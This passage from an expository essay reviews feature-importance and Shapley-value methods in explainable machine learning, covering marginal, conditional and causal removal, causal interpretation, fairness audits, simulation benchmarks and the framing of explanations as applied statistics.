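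Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal on causal grounds. They distinguish observing a feature's value from setting it. Setting one input of a program does not change its other inputs, so the removed features should keep their unconditional distribution. SHAP's theoretical justification used conditional expectations, which its software approximated with unconditional ones. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the unconditional expectations were the right definition and that later attempts to improve the approximation were mistaken.

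Chen and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another option: setting features by intervening in the world, so that the remaining features can respond. The table applies all three options to a case with Y = 1 and X2 = 2. X1 is then −1, the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 0.

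| Removal method | Prediction with only X1 known or set | Prediction with only X2 known or set | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Causal | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this case, X1 is the only feature associated with Y, but every method gives X2 a positive score. So a method that is "true to the data" because it removes features conditionally can still lack the statistical association property. The causal version even gives X1 a score of 0.

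The disagreement is about which purposes require the property, not about the arithmetic. Haufe and colleagues consider it necessary for checking models and data, for scientific discovery and for choosing interventions. Including all checking of models and data seems too broad, because they also describe a developer who wants to find and delete the features that a model doesn't use. That developer must keep X2, but a method with the property would score it 0. Pattern can also make the opposite mistake and give an unused feature a nonzero score. In the running example, predictor A doesn't use X2, but X2's covariance with A's output is 0.8.

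Their warning does hold for claims about the data. Suppose X1 and X2 were independent and Y were their sum. The best predictor would still be x1 + x2 and X2 would still have a PFI of 2, but X2 would carry information about Y instead of removing noise. We cannot tell the two cases apart from the formula or the PFI.

### Causes without importance and importance without causes

People often use importance scores to decide what to change, but a feature can have a high score without affecting the outcome, because many good predictors are caused by the outcome. For instance, a symptom helps to predict the disease that causes it, but treating the symptom does not cure the disease.

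In the suppressor example, X1 is an effect of Y, and changing X1 or X2 does not affect Y. A counterfactual explanation would still recommend raising both inputs by 0.5 to increase the prediction by 1. Haufe and colleagues say that this advice is relevant only for changing the model's output, and that using it to try to change the real outcome would be irresponsible. They cite a result by Karimi and colleagues that recommending effective changes generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships, which observational data cannot provide.

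A real cause can also have no LOCO importance. Suppose that the dose X of a drug has variance 1, that it affects a hormone level M, and that M affects the outcome:

M = X + noise

Y = M + noise

The two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. Raising the dose by 1 raises Y by 1 on average. But the best predictor of Y is M, so X has a LOCO importance of 0. If nobody had recorded M, the LOCO importance of X would be 1.

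Assigning the dose at random does not change these numbers. Randomisation makes causal relevance equivalent to marginal relevance. The proof by Raskutti and colleagues also assumes that each person's recorded outcome is the one that the assigned value produces, and that the experiment can assign every value we want to compare. The result does not apply to LOCO, which compares people with the same values of the other features, including M.

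In a randomised trial, the LOCO importance of the treatment does have a causal interpretation if all the other features were recorded before patients were assigned to treatments. The treatment cannot have affected those features, so among patients with the same earlier measurements, any difference in average outcome between treatments is an effect of the treatment. A positive LOCO importance under squared loss means that such an effect exists for some patients.

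The size of the score is still a poor guide to the size of the effect. If the trial treats each patient with probability p and the treatment changes every outcome by t, then

LOCO = p(1 − p) · t²

The drug's importance score is 0.25t² when half of the patients are treated and 0.09t² when a tenth are. The same drug looks almost three times as important in the first trial, and neither score shows whether it helps or harms.

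Laboratories that switch off individual genes have this kind of control, but even their results can support different claims. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish genes that respond directly to the switched-off gene from genes that respond only through others. They suggest that direct effects are arguably more relevant to choosing drug targets, and propose isolating a direct effect by conditioning on the responses of all the other genes. This method also requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the gene of interest and one of the genes in between. Otherwise, conditioning can create a spurious association, as it did for earaches and cancer among people who chew gum.

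### Protected attributes

An auditor cannot conclude that a model is fair just because a protected attribute, such as age or sex, has no importance. Raskutti and colleagues describe common fairness criteria as different kinds of irrelevance, and a lack of importance does not establish which of these hold. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute. Equalised odds requires this independence only among people with the same true outcome. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions, which they interpret as no change in the prediction when only the attribute changes. Counterfactual fairness concerns whether the predictions change when we set the attribute to another value and let the other features respond.

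Let X2 be a person's age, on a standardised scale. The two examples then give opposite results on almost every criterion:

| Criterion | Predictor x1 in the running example | Predictor x1 + x2 in the suppressor example |
|---|---|---|
| PFI of age | 0 | 2 |
| No change when only age changes | Satisfied | Violated |
| Demographic parity | Violated, with a correlation of 0.8 | Satisfied |
| Equalised odds | Violated, with a correlation of 0.69 given Y | Satisfied |
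| Counterfactual fairness | Depends on why X1 and age are correlated | Satisfied if the equation for X1 is causal |

In the running example, PFI, CFI and LOCO all give age a score of 0, but the predictions track age closely through X1. Ignoring an attribute guarantees demographic parity only if the features the model uses are jointly independent of that attribute. For equalised odds, the guarantee requires them to be jointly independent of the attribute given Y.

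In the suppressor example, an auditor who saw the high PFI might demand that the developers remove age. The best remaining predictor, x1/2, has a risk of 0.5 instead of 0 and a correlation of −0.71 with age. Removing age would therefore make the predictions less accurate and introduce the dependence that the auditor wanted to prevent. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a similar medical example, in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes but the disease is equally common in both. A model needs to know a patient's sex to correct for this difference, and a clinician who saw the importance score for sex could wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

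Raskutti and colleagues also suggest testing for proxies by checking whether a feature is associated with the attribute given all the other features. This test would detect neither of two exact copies of a proxy, for the same reason that both have a LOCO importance of 0.

Their version of counterfactual fairness is weaker than the usual one because it compares the distribution of predictions over the whole population, rather than predictions for the same person. If changing the attribute changed which people a model approved but not the share it approved, the model would satisfy only the weaker version.

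The criteria can also conflict. If an outcome is more common in one group, a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity. An auditor cannot use importance scores to decide which criterion to require.

### Ten mechanisms with known answers

Raskutti and colleagues simulated data from ten mechanisms to see which kinds of relevance the methods respond to. Each mechanism had 18 features, 12 of which were pure noise. They drew samples of 50, 500 and 5,000 cases, with seven repeats of each. In four mechanisms, the outcome depended on all six of the other features, through a weighted sum, squares, products of pairs or an exclusive-or rule. In the remaining six, the correct answer for some features depended on the definition:

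| Mechanism | Features in question | Irrelevant in these senses | Relevant in these senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Noisy copies of the features that determine Y | Conditional, risk-based, functional, causal | Marginal |
| Hidden confounders | All six features | Causal | All the others |
| Mediated chains | Features upstream of the last one | Conditional, risk-based, functional | Marginal, causal |
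| Redundant pairs | The second feature in each pair | Conditional, risk-based, causal | Marginal, functional |
| Quadratic proxies, linear predictors | Noisy squares of the features that determine Y | Conditional, functional, causal | Marginal, risk-based |
| Changing variance | Features that affect only the variance of Y | Risk-based, functional | Marginal, conditional, causal |

The classification of redundant pairs is only approximately right. Both features in a pair appear in the equation for Y, and the second is a noisy copy of the first. The second feature is therefore conditionally relevant, though only slightly. If the equation is causal, changing the second feature also changes Y.

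For each method, the researchers calculated what share of the total importance went to features that are irrelevant in each sense. They reported the following results for continuous outcomes and 500 cases:

- LOCO detected the squared effects but missed the products and the exclusive-or pairs. On the redundant pairs, it gave all six features so little importance that they were hard to tell from the noise features.
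- SAGE did worse than every other method on the mediated chains, because it credited the upstream features.
- Knockoffs gave the proxies scores near zero despite their high correlation with Y, and separated them from the relevant features better in larger samples. On the redundant pairs, some importance went to the second feature.
- Permutation importance did well on the squares, the interactions and the quadratic proxies, but credited both features in the redundant pairs.

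These results mix differences in definition with differences in estimation. The researchers computed permutation importance on the true function, but they computed LOCO and SAGE using trained models, usually boosted trees. In the products and exclusive-or mechanisms, each feature has a LOCO importance of 9 under squared loss in the population, but LOCO missed these features because the trained models did not find the interactions. SAGE's result on the chains counts as an error only under the conditional, risk-based or functional definition, since the upstream features are causes of Y.

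The methods disagreed similarly on real data, where the correct answers were unknown. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods to a random forest that distinguished 362 ductal from 99 lobular tumours using 300 molecular measurements. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, but knockoffs found no association between it and tumour type given the other features. Knockoffs and the lasso gave high scores to one microRNA, a small molecule that regulates genes, although the forest's average prediction hardly changed with the microRNA's level. MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, probably because so many measurements were correlated. A laboratory that could study only one molecule would choose differently depending on the method.

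### Explanations as applied statistics

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg propose treating explanations as statistics that summarise complicated functions. A correlation coefficient reduces a dataset to one number, and trained analysts know that it can miss a curved relationship and does not establish a cause. If a SHAP value is a similar summary, researchers need to work out which questions they can answer with it before anyone relies on it.

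Haufe and colleagues similarly propose that researchers first establish what users need to know, then state the problem formally, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. Current practice falls short of this. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mainly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched their intuition.

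Applied statistics has often had the same problem. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recalls Breiman's complaint that researchers used significance tests on linear regression coefficients to draw conclusions about the world without knowing whether the model fitted the data. The essay adds that importance calculated from an inaccurate model may not reflect the process that generated the data. Even an accurate model can give weight to a feature unrelated to Y, as the predictor x1 + x2 does despite having zero risk.

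A precise definition may also be the wrong one for the user's purpose. Haufe and colleagues accept that nobody can formally prove a definition matches what users want to know, and they recommend that teams from several disciplines agree on the definition. Even then, people may not use the explanation as intended. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no link between providing explanations and how well people and AI systems performed together. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people tended to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

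The analogy is also weaker for questions about a deployed model. Statisticians usually have to infer a population's properties from a limited sample, but an engineer can run the model on any input she chooses and observe the result. This does not help with claims about the world. For example, she could run the model x1 + x2 on a million chosen inputs and still not learn that X2 is independent of Y.
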